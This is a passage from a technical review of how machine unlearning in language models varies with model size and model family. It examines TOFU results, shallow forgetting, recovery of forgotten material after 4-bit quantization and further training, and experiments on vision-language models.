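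Jang and colleagues also reduced the loss by dividing the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearning one group at a time, and average accuracy hardly fell. The loss also depended on what the passages contained. On the 1.3B model, ten epochs of GA on eight passages lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points when the passages were emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patents. That gap is wider than the difference between the 125M and 2.7B models in the main experiment.

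### MASC and SimNPO on four sizes of Qwen2.5

Di Gennaro and colleagues ran the fullest recent study of utility and size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on all of TOFU, then used SimNPO or their own method, MASC, to unlearn 10% of its authors.

MASC compares each token of a forget-set answer with the model's most likely alternatives. If $z(v)$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $S$ holds the ten likeliest other tokens, the margin is

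$$m_t = z(y_t) - \log\sum_{v\in S} e^{z(v)}$$

The margin exceeds 0.85 exactly when the answer token has more than 70% of the probability shared among these eleven tokens. Training lowers $z(y_t)$ and raises the alternatives only at positions where the margin is too high. A KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs on the retain set. MASC stops when at most 47.5% of the positions in a small sample of the forget set still exceed the 70% limit.

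A long answer becomes very unlikely when half its tokens are uncertain. If 21 of an answer's 40 tokens meet the limit, the model's probability of producing the whole answer is at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.0006. The rule limits only word-for-word reproduction, so the model could still give the same fact in other words.

Di Gennaro and colleagues summarised each score with a power law,

$$s(N) = C N^{\alpha}$$

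where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. An exponent of zero means that the score does not change with size, and an exponent of 0.15 means that it rises by 41% when the model becomes ten times larger.

After fine-tuning and before unlearning, larger models answered questions about the authors more accurately. Exact recall, the overlap with the correct answer when the question has its original wording, grew with model size with an exponent of 0.269, or about 103% from 0.5B to 7B. Recall from paraphrased questions grew with an exponent of 0.111, or about 34% over the same range.

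Unlearning removed most of these differences. The scores below come from the fitted curves, so the measured scores vary around them. R² is the share of the variation between sizes that the curve explains.

| Method | Score after unlearning | 0.5B | 7B | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Exact recall | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.004 | 0.34 |
| SimNPO | Paraphrased recall | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.019 | 0.45 |
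| SimNPO | Utility | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.149 | 0.99 |
| MASC | Exact recall | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.018 | 0.41 |
| MASC | Paraphrased recall | 0.32 | 0.29 | −0.041 | 0.36 |
| MASC | Utility | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.157 | 0.96 |

Recall of the forget set is about the same at 0.5B and 7B, but utility is roughly 50% higher at 7B. With MASC, recall is similar across sizes partly because the stopping rule sets the same target at every size. SimNPO has no such rule and gave the same pattern.

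### Higher utility may only reflect a better starting point

Di Gennaro and colleagues interpret these results as larger models preserving more utility, but their tables do not give the fine-tuned Qwen models' utility before unlearning. If that utility also rose by about 50% between 0.5B and 7B, the 7B model lost about the same share of its utility as the 0.5B model.

A rise of that size is plausible, because exact recall of the forget set doubled over the same range before unlearning. Fine-tuning treated the forget and retain sets alike, so recall of the retained authors probably doubled too. That recall is one of the nine scores that make up TOFU's model utility. The other eight may have grown more slowly, and depending on how much more slowly, the share of utility retained could have risen, stayed level or fallen.

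*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment on ordinary fine-tuning. It trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 14B on science questions and tracked their earlier abilities. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities was the same at every size.

The models' starting points also affect how to interpret their similar recall scores. Before fine-tuning on TOFU, the 7B model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.425, compared with 0.198 for the 0.5B model. After unlearning, both scored about 0.4. The 7B model was therefore roughly back to its original overlap, while the 0.5B model still had about twice its original overlap. Some of the 0.5B model's extra overlap could come from the style of TOFU's answers, which a model retrained without the forget set would also learn. Even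 so, the 7B model had probably forgotten a larger share of what it had learned.

That last point favours larger models. If the 7B model forgot more of the forget set and still kept the same share of its utility, it unlearned more selectively. Measuring each model's utility before unlearning would show whether the shares were the same, and would take only one extra evaluation per model.

Studies that report both scores give mixed answers. On UNLamb, Llama models lost fewer MMLU points at 8B than at 1B with each of four methods. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested PURGE, which penalises whole responses that reveal the target, on Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. Five measures of utility stayed stable at every size, but the larger models retained more of the forget set. Results also conflict for models that process images. *Before Forgetting, Learn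 to Remember* (2026) found that GradDiff preserved slightly more general ability in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 than in the 7B version, while *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL kept 94% accuracy on retained questions at 4B and only 64% at 8B.

### Four sizes cannot predict the order at 70B

SimNPO has the higher utility at all four sizes on the fitted Qwen curves, but MASC's curve is slightly steeper. It is tempting to extend the curves and ask when MASC will overtake. They cross where

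$$0.4656\,N^{0.1489} = 0.4451\,N^{0.1572}$$

which gives an $N$ of about 227 billion parameters. This is more than 30 times the largest model tested. Both curves would also have passed a utility of 1, the highest possible score, at about 170B. The predicted crossing therefore happens at a utility that no model can reach.

The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors. If MASC's exponent were 0.1655 instead of 0.1572, the curves would cross at 15B, and if it were 0.1489, they would never cross. The two exponents differ by only 0.008, while the R² values imply a standard error of about 0.024 for that difference, treating the fits as independent. These data are compatible with MASC overtaking SimNPO soon, with SimNPO staying ahead, and with a gap that never changes.

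Changing the model family at the same size had a much larger effect. On the Qwen curves at 7B, SimNPO has a utility of 0.62 and MASC has 0.60. On Llama-2-7B, Di Gennaro and colleagues report a higher utility for MASC, at 0.666, than for SimNPO, at 0.596 in one table and 0.614 in another.

MASC's lead on Llama also depends on what counts as utility. Its overall utility score ended above the model's original 0.628, although it did worse on the retained authors. Overlap with the correct answers about them fell from 0.981 to 0.899, and the probability of those answers fell from 0.989 to 0.832. The overall score can only have risen because the model did better on real authors or general facts, the other parts of the average. On the retained authors alone, SimNPO beat MASC on all three measures. A developer who cares most about material close to the forget set would choose SimNPO on both models,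 provided it forgets enough. It may not on Llama, where its overlap with the answers it was meant to forget was still 0.65, compared with 0.37 for MASC.

### Why size might protect other knowledge

Research on ordinary fine-tuning offers a possible mechanism, because a model that learns new material also tends to forget some of the old. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained models of 41M to 1.27B parameters from scratch. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting their original training data. This formula fitted the results:

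$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on the original data, $D$ is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning set and $N$ is the number of parameters. The researchers mixed some original data into the fine-tuning, and $p$ is its share. The other letters are constants, which they fitted separately for each kind of text.

The exponent $\alpha$ ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so making a model ten times larger divides the middle term by between 2 and 6.5. For scientific papers and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the fitted formula gives a rise in loss of 0.68 for the 41M model and 0.11 for the 1.27B model. Larger models retained much more old knowledge in these experiments, but the learning rate may account for part of the effect, because the two largest models used 0.00001 and the three smaller ones used about 0.000033.

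Bethune and colleagues suggest that a small model has to divide its limited capacity between old and new material, while a large one has room for both. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a small model trained on so much data that it is nearly full may be unable to learn anything new without overwriting something.

This explanation fits unlearning only loosely, because a model that unlearns has little new material to store and so should not run out of room. A related explanation fits better. In a small model, the weights that store a forget-set passage are also used for many other things, and a larger model can keep those uses more separate. That would explain why GA ruined GPT-Neo 125M but spared the 2.7B model when both unlearned the same number of passages. However, the experiments measured only the damage, which a badly chosen learning rate could also have caused.

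According to the formula, drawing 1% of the fine-tuning data from the original training set reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger, a factor between 3.6 and 92 depending on the kind of text. In the scientific papers example, the loss then rises by only 0.22 for the 41M model and 0.07 for the 1.27B model, and the difference between the two sizes shrinks from 0.57 to 0.14.

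Retain-set training plays a similar role in unlearning. If the analogy holds, size should matter most for methods without such protection, such as GA, and little for methods that have it. The GPT-Neo results are consistent with this. With 128 passages, GA and ICU differed by 8 to 18 points, while ICU's losses at the three model sizes were within half a point of each other. Unlearning with good retain data on a small model may therefore do less damage than unlearning without retain data on a large one.

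### Why studies of fine-tuning disagree about size

Other studies of fine-tuning have mixed results on whether larger models forget less. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found consistently more forgetting in larger models over a wide range of sizes. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B forgot much less than the 0.5B version. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent trend across small, medium and large models for most abilities.

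Researchers even disagree about what one of the best-known studies, by Luo and colleagues, showed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises it as showing that forgetting increases with model size, while *RL's Razor* cites an earlier version as evidence that forgetting decreases.

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure the loss. Small models that start near chance on a test have little room to fall, so larger models appear to forget more. This is the same floor effect as in the SemEval competition. Luo and colleagues, for example, report a fall from 36.2% to 26.1% on the social-science part of MMLU, and a smaller model that starts near chance could not fall that far. The same effect made larger GPT-Neo models appear to forget more when GA was used with 128 passages.

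The amount of training data may also matter. The paper on regularized replay suggests that larger models forget less when they train on very large datasets, as in continued pre-training, but forget more in ordinary fine-tuning on smaller ones. If so, larger models would lose more general ability when they unlearn, because unlearning uses small datasets. However, Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less even with as few as 300,000 tokens.

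A third source of disagreement is how far the training goes. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting increases linearly with how well the model has learned the new data. This relationship explains 95% of the variation in forgetting on one dataset and 97% on another, across LoRA ranks from 8 to 256. Kalajdzievski infers that larger models forget more mainly because they learn the new data better. This is an extrapolation, since every experiment used Llama 2 7B, but it can be tested. The equivalent test for unlearning is to compare the utility of models of different sizes when they have forgotten the target data equally well. The paper also found that forgetting grows with the number of trained parameters. LoRA at a fixed rank trains more parameters in a wider model, so the same LoRA setting is not quite the same treatment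 at two sizes.

The learning rate can matter more than size. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and still found severe forgetting at some settings and almost none at others, with similar gains on the new task. Most of the loss appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, maths solutions or answers that follow detailed instructions. GPT-Neo 1.3B showed the same pattern after unlearning with GA, which lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points but its dialogue score by a quarter. Comparing sizes on MMLU alone could therefore miss much of the damage.

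## Do larger models forget more shallowly?

Larger models may forget more shallowly, but the only experiment that measured this directly used models of at most 210 million parameters. Forgetting is shallow when a model stops giving an answer in the form that researchers tested but still reveals it in another. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small models on invented biographies. After unlearning, the larger models answered fewer questions about the target people than the smaller ones did, but still completed more of their biographies. Evidence from 1B and 8B models concerns a related problem, the return of forgotten material when a developer compresses the model. In one common compression format, more returned at 8B than at 1B, but almost none returned at either size once the researchers changed how training rounded its numbers.

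### Invented biographies in four small models

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They gave each person a six-sentence biography and a set of six questions, such as which company the person worked for. They drew each biography sentence from 50 templates, so the wording varied, but they always phrased each kind of question the same way.

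Half the people formed the retain set. A sixth were a "high-count" group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in new wordings, and another sixth were a "low-count" group. The researchers used the last sixth to measure utility. They trained GPT-2 models of 20M, 50M, 124M and 210M parameters from scratch on all the biographies, but only on the questions about the retain set. To answer a question about anyone else, a model had to extract a fact it had seen only in a biography. By the end of training, the models answered about 80% of these questions correctly and completed nearly all the biographies.

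The researchers then removed one attribute at a time, such as employers, from either the high-count or the low-count group. They used only questions for this and left the biographies out. With $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer, and subscripts $f$ and $r$ for the forget and retain sets, their loss was

$$L = L_{\text{forget}}(y_f|x_f) + \alpha\,\big[L_{\text{CE}}(y_r|x_r) + L_{\text{CE}}(x_r)\big] + \delta\,L_{\text{CE}}(x_f)$$

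where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The last term trains the model on the wording of the forget-set questions, which are normal English even when the answers have to go. It made training more stable, especially for the larger models.

Each model then had to answer the questions and, in a separate test, fill in the missing fact when given the start of a biography. A model retrained without the target people would fail both tests. No part of the loss rewarded remembering the biographies, so the loss does not explain why a model could still complete any of them.

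### Results for the three methods

Gradient ascent worked well if judged by questions alone. When the 20M model unlearned employers, its accuracy on the target questions fell well below 20% for both the high-count and low-count groups. Biography completion fell much less for the high-count group, which ended about 20 points above the low-count group. The gap between the two tests widened as models grew, because larger models answered fewer of the target questions but completed more of the target biographies. These results are averages over four attributes and three random seeds, with each score divided by its value before unlearning.

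**SimNPO** gave the same pattern. Frequent biographies survived better than rare ones, and larger models kept more of the text.

**Refusal training** teaches the model to answer "I don't know". Biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorised the phrase, which had never appeared in their training data, as a response to the target questions. Model size could hardly make this forgetting shallower, because the models had lost almost none of the stored text.

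The experiment gives no sign that model size changes how the methods rank. Refusal training removed the least text, and the other two methods, GA and SimNPO, followed the same trend. Krishnan and colleagues plot their results as curves and do not rank GA against SimNPO at each size, so the order of those two could still change with size.

The choice of test affects the ranking more. Suppose refusal training lowers a model's score on questions from 0.80 to 0.08 and its score on biographies from 0.99 to 0.97. The share forgotten is 0.90 on the first test and 0.02 on the second, so the same method could rank first or last. DPO, which also teaches models to prefer answers such as "I don't know", came first in several of the TOFU comparisons between 1B and 8B, which used only questions. However, TOFU models learn about the invented authors only from questions and answers, so they have no biography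 text to retain after unlearning. Testing only with questions is a more serious problem for facts that a model learned from ordinary documents.

### Other reasons the larger models might keep more text

The two larger models had different unlearning settings from the two smaller ones:

| Model | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Weight on retain loss ($\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 8 | 256 | 0.0002 | 20 |
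| 50M | 8 | 512 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| 124M | 12 | 768 | 0.00008 | 25 |
| 210M | 12 | 1,024 | 0.00008 | 25 |

The researchers used their lowest learning rate and highest retain weight for the larger models. Gentler training could explain why these models retained more of the biographies, but they should then also have answered more of the target questions, and they answered fewer. The lower rate may also have mainly offset the models' greater width, since wider layers tend to change more per step at the same rate. Comparing 20M with 50M, and 124M with 210M, avoids the problem because the models in each pair have the same settings and number of layers.

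Differences in initial memorisation are harder to rule out. All the models completed about 99% of the biographies before unlearning, but the 210M model may still have memorised them more strongly than the 20M model did. The frequency results suggest that such hidden differences matter, because biographies the models had seen ten times as often survived unlearning better, even though the models had completed both groups almost perfectly beforehand.

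The largest model is also very small by current standards. A 1B model has about five times as many parameters and a 70B model has more than 300 times as many, so applying the trend to either is an extrapolation.

Results from larger models do not clearly show that they forget more shallowly. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 7B and found about the same recall of the forget set at every size after unlearning, even when they paraphrased the questions. That does not contradict Krishnan and colleagues, because the paraphrased prompts were still questions rather than text to complete. A similar experiment with text completion would be a better check.

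### Frequent and rare facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues also tested real facts on OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They used three sets of questions, covering capitals, book authors and assorted facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data. China and Beijing appeared together 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. The typical frequent fact appeared 170 to 820 times as often as the typical rare one, depending on the set.

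The researchers unlearned either the frequent or the rare facts and used facts of medium frequency as the retain set. They then asked the model reworded questions. In a separate test, they showed it a question with its answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

For a similar loss of utility, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones on both tests. It often kept answering questions about the frequent facts, and where it stopped, its true/false score stayed at 99% or more of the starting value. A developer who checked only the written answers would have concluded that the model had forgotten these facts, even though it could still recognise them.

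The true/false test seems to have included only correct answers, so a model that always favoured "True" would get a perfect score. Two of the ten worked examples in the prompt are also mislabelled. They mark "No" as a false answer to whether sharks are mammals and to whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. But a general preference for "True" cannot fully explain the scores, because the rare facts scored lower on the same test.

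Utility scores likewise fell on tests that required written answers but held steady on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which use only the model's probabilities.

This experiment used one model size, so it can't show a trend with size. The tests on the GPT-2 models support the claim that the gap between answering questions and completing biographies grows with size. Krishnan and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that the mismatch between probability-based and generation-based tests gets worse as models grow, but both GPT-2 tests score text that the model generates. The UNLamb experiments support the frequency effect. Borisiuk and colleagues concluded from them that popular facts were harder to forget, although the settings accounted for much of that result.

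### More copies of a fact, or a separate route to it?

Krishnan and colleagues infer that complete erasure gets harder as models grow. Two explanations fit their results, and each would require a different remedy.

One possible reason larger models forget more shallowly is that they have room to store the same fact in several places. A model may use some of these places to answer questions and others to continue a text. Unlearning on questions would then change only the places the model uses to answer them. To remove the fact fully, a developer would have to include every form of it in the forget set, and larger models would need more forms.

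The other is separation. A larger model may store the fact once but have more specialised machinery for turning stored text into answers. Unlearning on questions would then damage that machinery and leave the fact intact. The model would look highly selective because it lost little besides the target answers, but it would still contain the information the developer wanted to remove.

One result fits separation better. When the 20M model unlearned employers, its question-answering score for people in the utility group, who were not targets of the unlearning, dropped by 25%, while its biography score for them dropped by only 10%. The damage spread through question answering in general. This result comes from the smallest model, so it does not explain the trend with size.

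Researchers could separate the two explanations more cleanly by reversing the experiment, unlearning on the biographies and then testing the model on the questions. The model should still answer many of the questions if it stores separate copies of the facts, but it should fail both tests if the questions and text rely on one copy and that copy is removed. Repeating this at all four sizes would show which effect grows with model size, without training new models from scratch.

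A second test could use the difficulty measure that Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They add small random noise $\delta$ to all the weights $\theta$ and record how much the model's predictions of a text change:

$$\text{MRD} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_\delta \sum_t \frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

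Here $P_t$ is the log-probability of the text's $t$-th token. A low value means that noise hardly changes the model's predictions on the text, and Feng and colleagues found that such texts are harder to unlearn. These texts tend to be common or closely related to other training examples. If larger models store more copies of each fact, the same relative amount of noise should disturb their predictions less. But a low value would not prove that a model stores several copies, because a single strongly memorised copy could also resist noise.

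### Circuits behind facts that are hard to remove

A more direct approach is to trace which parts of a model produce an answer. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for TOFU on a 1B Llama model in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*. A *circuit* is the set of connections between a model's components that matter for a particular prediction. The researchers find it by estimating how much the output would change if they altered the signal passing through each connection.

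They first looked for forget-set examples that were consistently easy or hard to unlearn over five runs, and built a reference circuit for each group. They then scored every other example by how closely its circuit resembled the two references. If $s_E$ is its similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one, the difficulty score is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

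An example with similarities of 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.64, which puts it closer to the hard end. The researchers used these scores to build easier and harder forget sets, then ran each method on them without changing its settings. The table gives the amount forgotten on a scale from 0 to 100. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget.

| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
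|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

The hard set reduced forgetting by 14 points on average, but the ranking of the four methods was the same on all three sets. Feng and colleagues found a less stable ranking when they compared NPO and GradDiff on randomly chosen examples. NPO preserved performance better for most of them, but GradDiff did for some. A comparison between model sizes therefore needs to use the same examples at every size, and enough of them to average out such differences.

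Easy examples relied on a few heavily used connections in the early and middle layers. Hard examples used a wider variety of connections, including more near the output. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundant storage. That would fit the first explanation if larger models had more such circuits, but all their TOFU results come from a single model size.

The interpretation also goes further than the evidence. A circuit with many parts could hold several copies of a fact, so that disabling one part would leave the answer intact, or it could be one long chain, so that disabling any part would destroy the answer. The number of connections alone doesn't show which is the case. The differences are also modest. The connection most skewed toward hard examples appeared in 31% of their circuits and 13% of the circuits for easy examples.

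Researchers also disagree on which examples are hard. Cheng and colleagues compared their scores with Feng and colleagues' measure, rescaled so that higher values mean harder on both. The correlation was −0.27, so examples that were harder on one measure tended slightly to be easier on the other.

Circuit tracing would still be a good way to study Krishnan and colleagues' models. At each size, researchers could trace the circuit the model uses to answer a question about a person's employer and the one it uses to complete the same fact in the biography. Under separation, the two circuits should share the connections that retrieve the fact and differ nearer the output, so disabling the shared part would make the model fail both tests. Under redundancy, the circuits should overlap less as models grow, and disabling one should leave the other working.

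### How much returns after 4-bit rounding

Developers often store a finished model's weights in four bits each instead of 16 to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that protect the retain set kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The researchers think this happens because these methods change the weights so little that the original and unlearned weights often round to the same values.

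In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) removed 10% of TOFU's authors from 1B and 8B Llama models, then rounded the weights to two common 4-bit formats, FP4 and NF4. The table gives the average probability of the forget-set answers, in percent, so lower is better. "Random rounding" is a change to the training procedure, explained below.

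| Method | 1B: unrounded | 1B: FP4 | 1B: NF4 | 8B: unrounded | 8B: FP4 | 8B: NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 21.3 | 27.6 | 22.8 | 14.1 | 35.8 | 19.2 |
| GradDiff | 4.8 | 34.5 | 14.1 | 2.2 | 62.7 | 7.2 |
| NPO, random rounding | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| GradDiff, random rounding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, far more of the forgotten material returned at 8B than at 1B in the FP4 format. For NPO the rise was 22 points at 8B and 6 at 1B, and for GradDiff it was 61 and 30. In NF4, the rise was larger at 8B for NPO but larger at 1B for GradDiff. The 1B figures average three runs and the 8B figures only two.

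Rounding to FP4 also reversed the ranking of the two methods at both model sizes, with GradDiff producing more forgetting before rounding and NPO producing more after it. A developer who plans to compress a model should therefore compare unlearning methods on the compressed version.

Part of the difference between sizes comes from FP4 damaging the 1B model more. Before any unlearning, FP4 lowers the 1B model's forget-set score from 87 to 51, so only about 46 points could return after GradDiff, and 30 of them (65%) did. For NPO the share was 21%. The 8B model seems to lose less from rounding, since the version unlearned with GradDiff scored 84 on the retain set in FP4. If the original 8B model would score about 85 on the forget set in FP4, the shares at 8B are 73% for GradDiff and 31% for NPO. If it would score 95, they are 65% and 27%. In both cases, a slightly larger share returns at 8B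 than at 1B after NPO, but for GradDiff the difference may disappear.

The bottom two rows of the table point to rounding during training, which has little to do with how models store facts. Many training programs keep weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00006 is rounded away. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical step is smaller than that, so the weight never moves. Near 0.002, the values are eight times closer together, so some steps do change the weight.

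Yuan and Yuan found that about 90% of the weights did not change at either size. Nearly all the unlearning took place in weights close to zero, and FP4 rounds many of those to the same few values, which erases the change. Random rounding rounds each update up or down by chance, with odds that make the average correct, so small updates add up. With random rounding as the only change, FP4 rounding raised NPO's score by less than one point at either size. The zeros for GradDiff are less informative, because the method had pushed the probabilities as low as they can go.

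This problem can distort comparisons between model sizes. OpenUnlearning, the shared code library, keeps only bf16 weights when it runs on one GPU, but its standard set-up for several GPUs also keeps 32-bit copies. A researcher who unlearns a 1B model on one GPU and an 8B model on four therefore changes the numerical precision as well as the model size. The larger model could appear to forget more deeply only because its small updates were preserved.

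### Further training

Further training can also bring back forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover this material even when the new training data is harmless and does not contain it.

Gradient ascent on its own can change a model enough that rounding does not restore the forgotten knowledge, but further training can still recover most of it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's score on the target material from 78.9 to 0. Neither 4-bit rounding nor various changes to the prompt raised the score, but further training brought it back to 78.2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise found that 4-bit rounding restored nothing when they used gradient ascent without protecting the retain set.

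No published study seems to compare how much unlearned information models of different sizes recover after further training. Such a study would need a control at each size, because larger models may learn new material faster. The control could be a model that never saw the forget set and receives the same further training. Only the unlearned model's advantage in speed over this control would be evidence that it had kept the information.

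## Do results carry over between model families of similar size?

Results do not carry over reliably between model families, even when the models are almost the same size. GA and NPO made Llama 8B forget popular facts but barely changed Gemma 7B, and the ranking of MASC and SimNPO reversed between Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two 2026 studies of vision-language models, which process images as well as text, provide more evidence. Together they cover three families, and both test LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and 13B.

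These models are relevant because each uses an ordinary language model to write its answers, and researchers apply the same unlearning losses to them. But some questions identify a person only by a photo. A model that no longer recognises the face will fail such a question even if it still stores the fact, so the results may not apply to text-only models.

### Six models at one learning rate

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (September 2026) uses 60 invented people, each with images, documents and attributes such as an ID number. The researchers trained six models on all 60 people and then removed five people. The main test has 42 questions about each person's attributes, and 28 of them identify the person by a face or fingerprint.

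Before unlearning, every model answered 98.6% of the questions about the five people and at least 99.7% of those about the others. The table gives the percentages afterwards.

| Model | GA: forget set | GA: retain set | GradDiff: forget set | GradDiff: retain set | NPO: forget set | NPO: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.8 | 97.0 | 44.8 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.7 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.7 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
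| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.9 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.6 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.8 | 66.5 | 82.9 | 98.7 | 67.6 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.9 |

GA made LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama-3.2-11B forget about the same amount, but Llama kept far more of its other knowledge, with a selectivity of 0.32 compared with 0.11 for LLaVA. The ranking of the three methods was also reversed between the two models. From best to worst, it was GA, GradDiff, NPO on Llama and NPO, GradDiff, GA on LLaVA, although the top two on LLaVA differed by little more than one question. Llama's ranking matches that of Qwen3-VL at 4B and 8B, so a change of family does not always change the ranking.

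The researchers conclude that neither the direction nor the strength of the scale effect carries over between architectures. However, they used the same learning rate for these three methods on every model and trained for a single epoch. In 11 of the 18 combinations above, the model still answered at least 85% of the forget-set questions, so unlearning had hardly begun. As in the SemEval competition, the same settings may have been too weak for some models and too strong for others. The families also differ in their training data and in how they process images, so the comparison cannot show that architecture is the cause.

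MMUnlearner, a stronger method, gave more consistent results. It updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set, and one version does this only in the language part of the model. With that version, Qwen3-VL retained much less at 8B than at 4B (64% against 94%), but it also answered far fewer of the forget-set questions (14% against 45%). Selectivity was similar at the two sizes, at 0.50 for 8B and 0.48 for 4B. It was 0.52 for both LLaVA models, but lower for Qwen3-VL-2B, at 0.39. The version that updates the vision part was less consistent, with selectivities of 0.68 on LLaVA 7B and 0.36 on LLaVA 13B.

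The effect of size also depended on how many people the researchers removed. When they removed one person, the language version left 14%, 24% and 26% of the answers on the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and 29% and 69% on the two LLaVA models. Larger models therefore kept more of the answers in both families, although the rise for Qwen was only five questions. When they removed five people, this pattern disappeared, with 40%, 45% and 14% of the answers left on the Qwen models and 42% on both LLaVA models.

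The researchers also tested whether a model could infer a person's identity from relationships and other clues. On LLaVA, the score after unlearning rose from 13% at 7B to 31% at 13B, which they interpret as more information remaining. The original LLaVA models, which had not been trained on these people, scored 62% and 67% on the same questions. Both unlearned models scored well below that, so the rise is weak evidence of how much information they retained.

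### The same LLaVA models in another study

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (May 2026) fine-tunes models on 20 invented people, then tries to make the models forget up to four of those people. It reports that models often fail to learn the people in such benchmarks properly, which makes any later test of forgetting unreliable. It therefore includes 100 questions and 100 images for each person. After fine-tuning, the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 gave the exact answer to 91.5% of the questions, and the 13B version to 96.4%.

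The table shows exact answers after four people were removed, for questions that name the person. Selectivity here assumes that each model began with the same score on the forget and retain sets.

| Method | 7B: forget set | 7B: retain set | 7B: selectivity | 13B: forget set | 13B: retain set | 13B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 28.6 | 74.6 | 0.50 | 40.7 | 78.1 | 0.39 |
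| GA | 27.1 | 56.7 | 0.32 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 0.29 |
| GA with KL penalty | 27.1 | 56.7 | 0.32 | 40.0 | 67.9 | 0.29 |
| DPO | 42.1 | 71.4 | 0.32 | 44.6 | 64.7 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 21.8 | 50.5 | 0.31 | 36.1 | 63.0 | 0.28 |

GradDiff is the most selective method at both sizes, so a developer who chose it based on the 7B results would have chosen correctly for the 13B model. It also ranks first at both sizes on questions that show only a photo. On those questions, GA is slightly more selective at 13B than at 7B, while GradDiff is slightly less selective.

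As the forget set grew from one person to four, the 7B model lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, while the 13B model's scores stayed nearly flat, most clearly with GradDiff. The researchers suggest that the larger model's spare parameters absorb the damage. But the 13B model also forgot less with every method, so its higher utility may partly reflect weaker unlearning. With GradDiff, both models kept about 81% of their starting score on questions that named the person.

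The 13B model also kept more of its general ability. On MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, NPO lowered the 7B model's score by 2.6 points and the 13B model's by 0.3.

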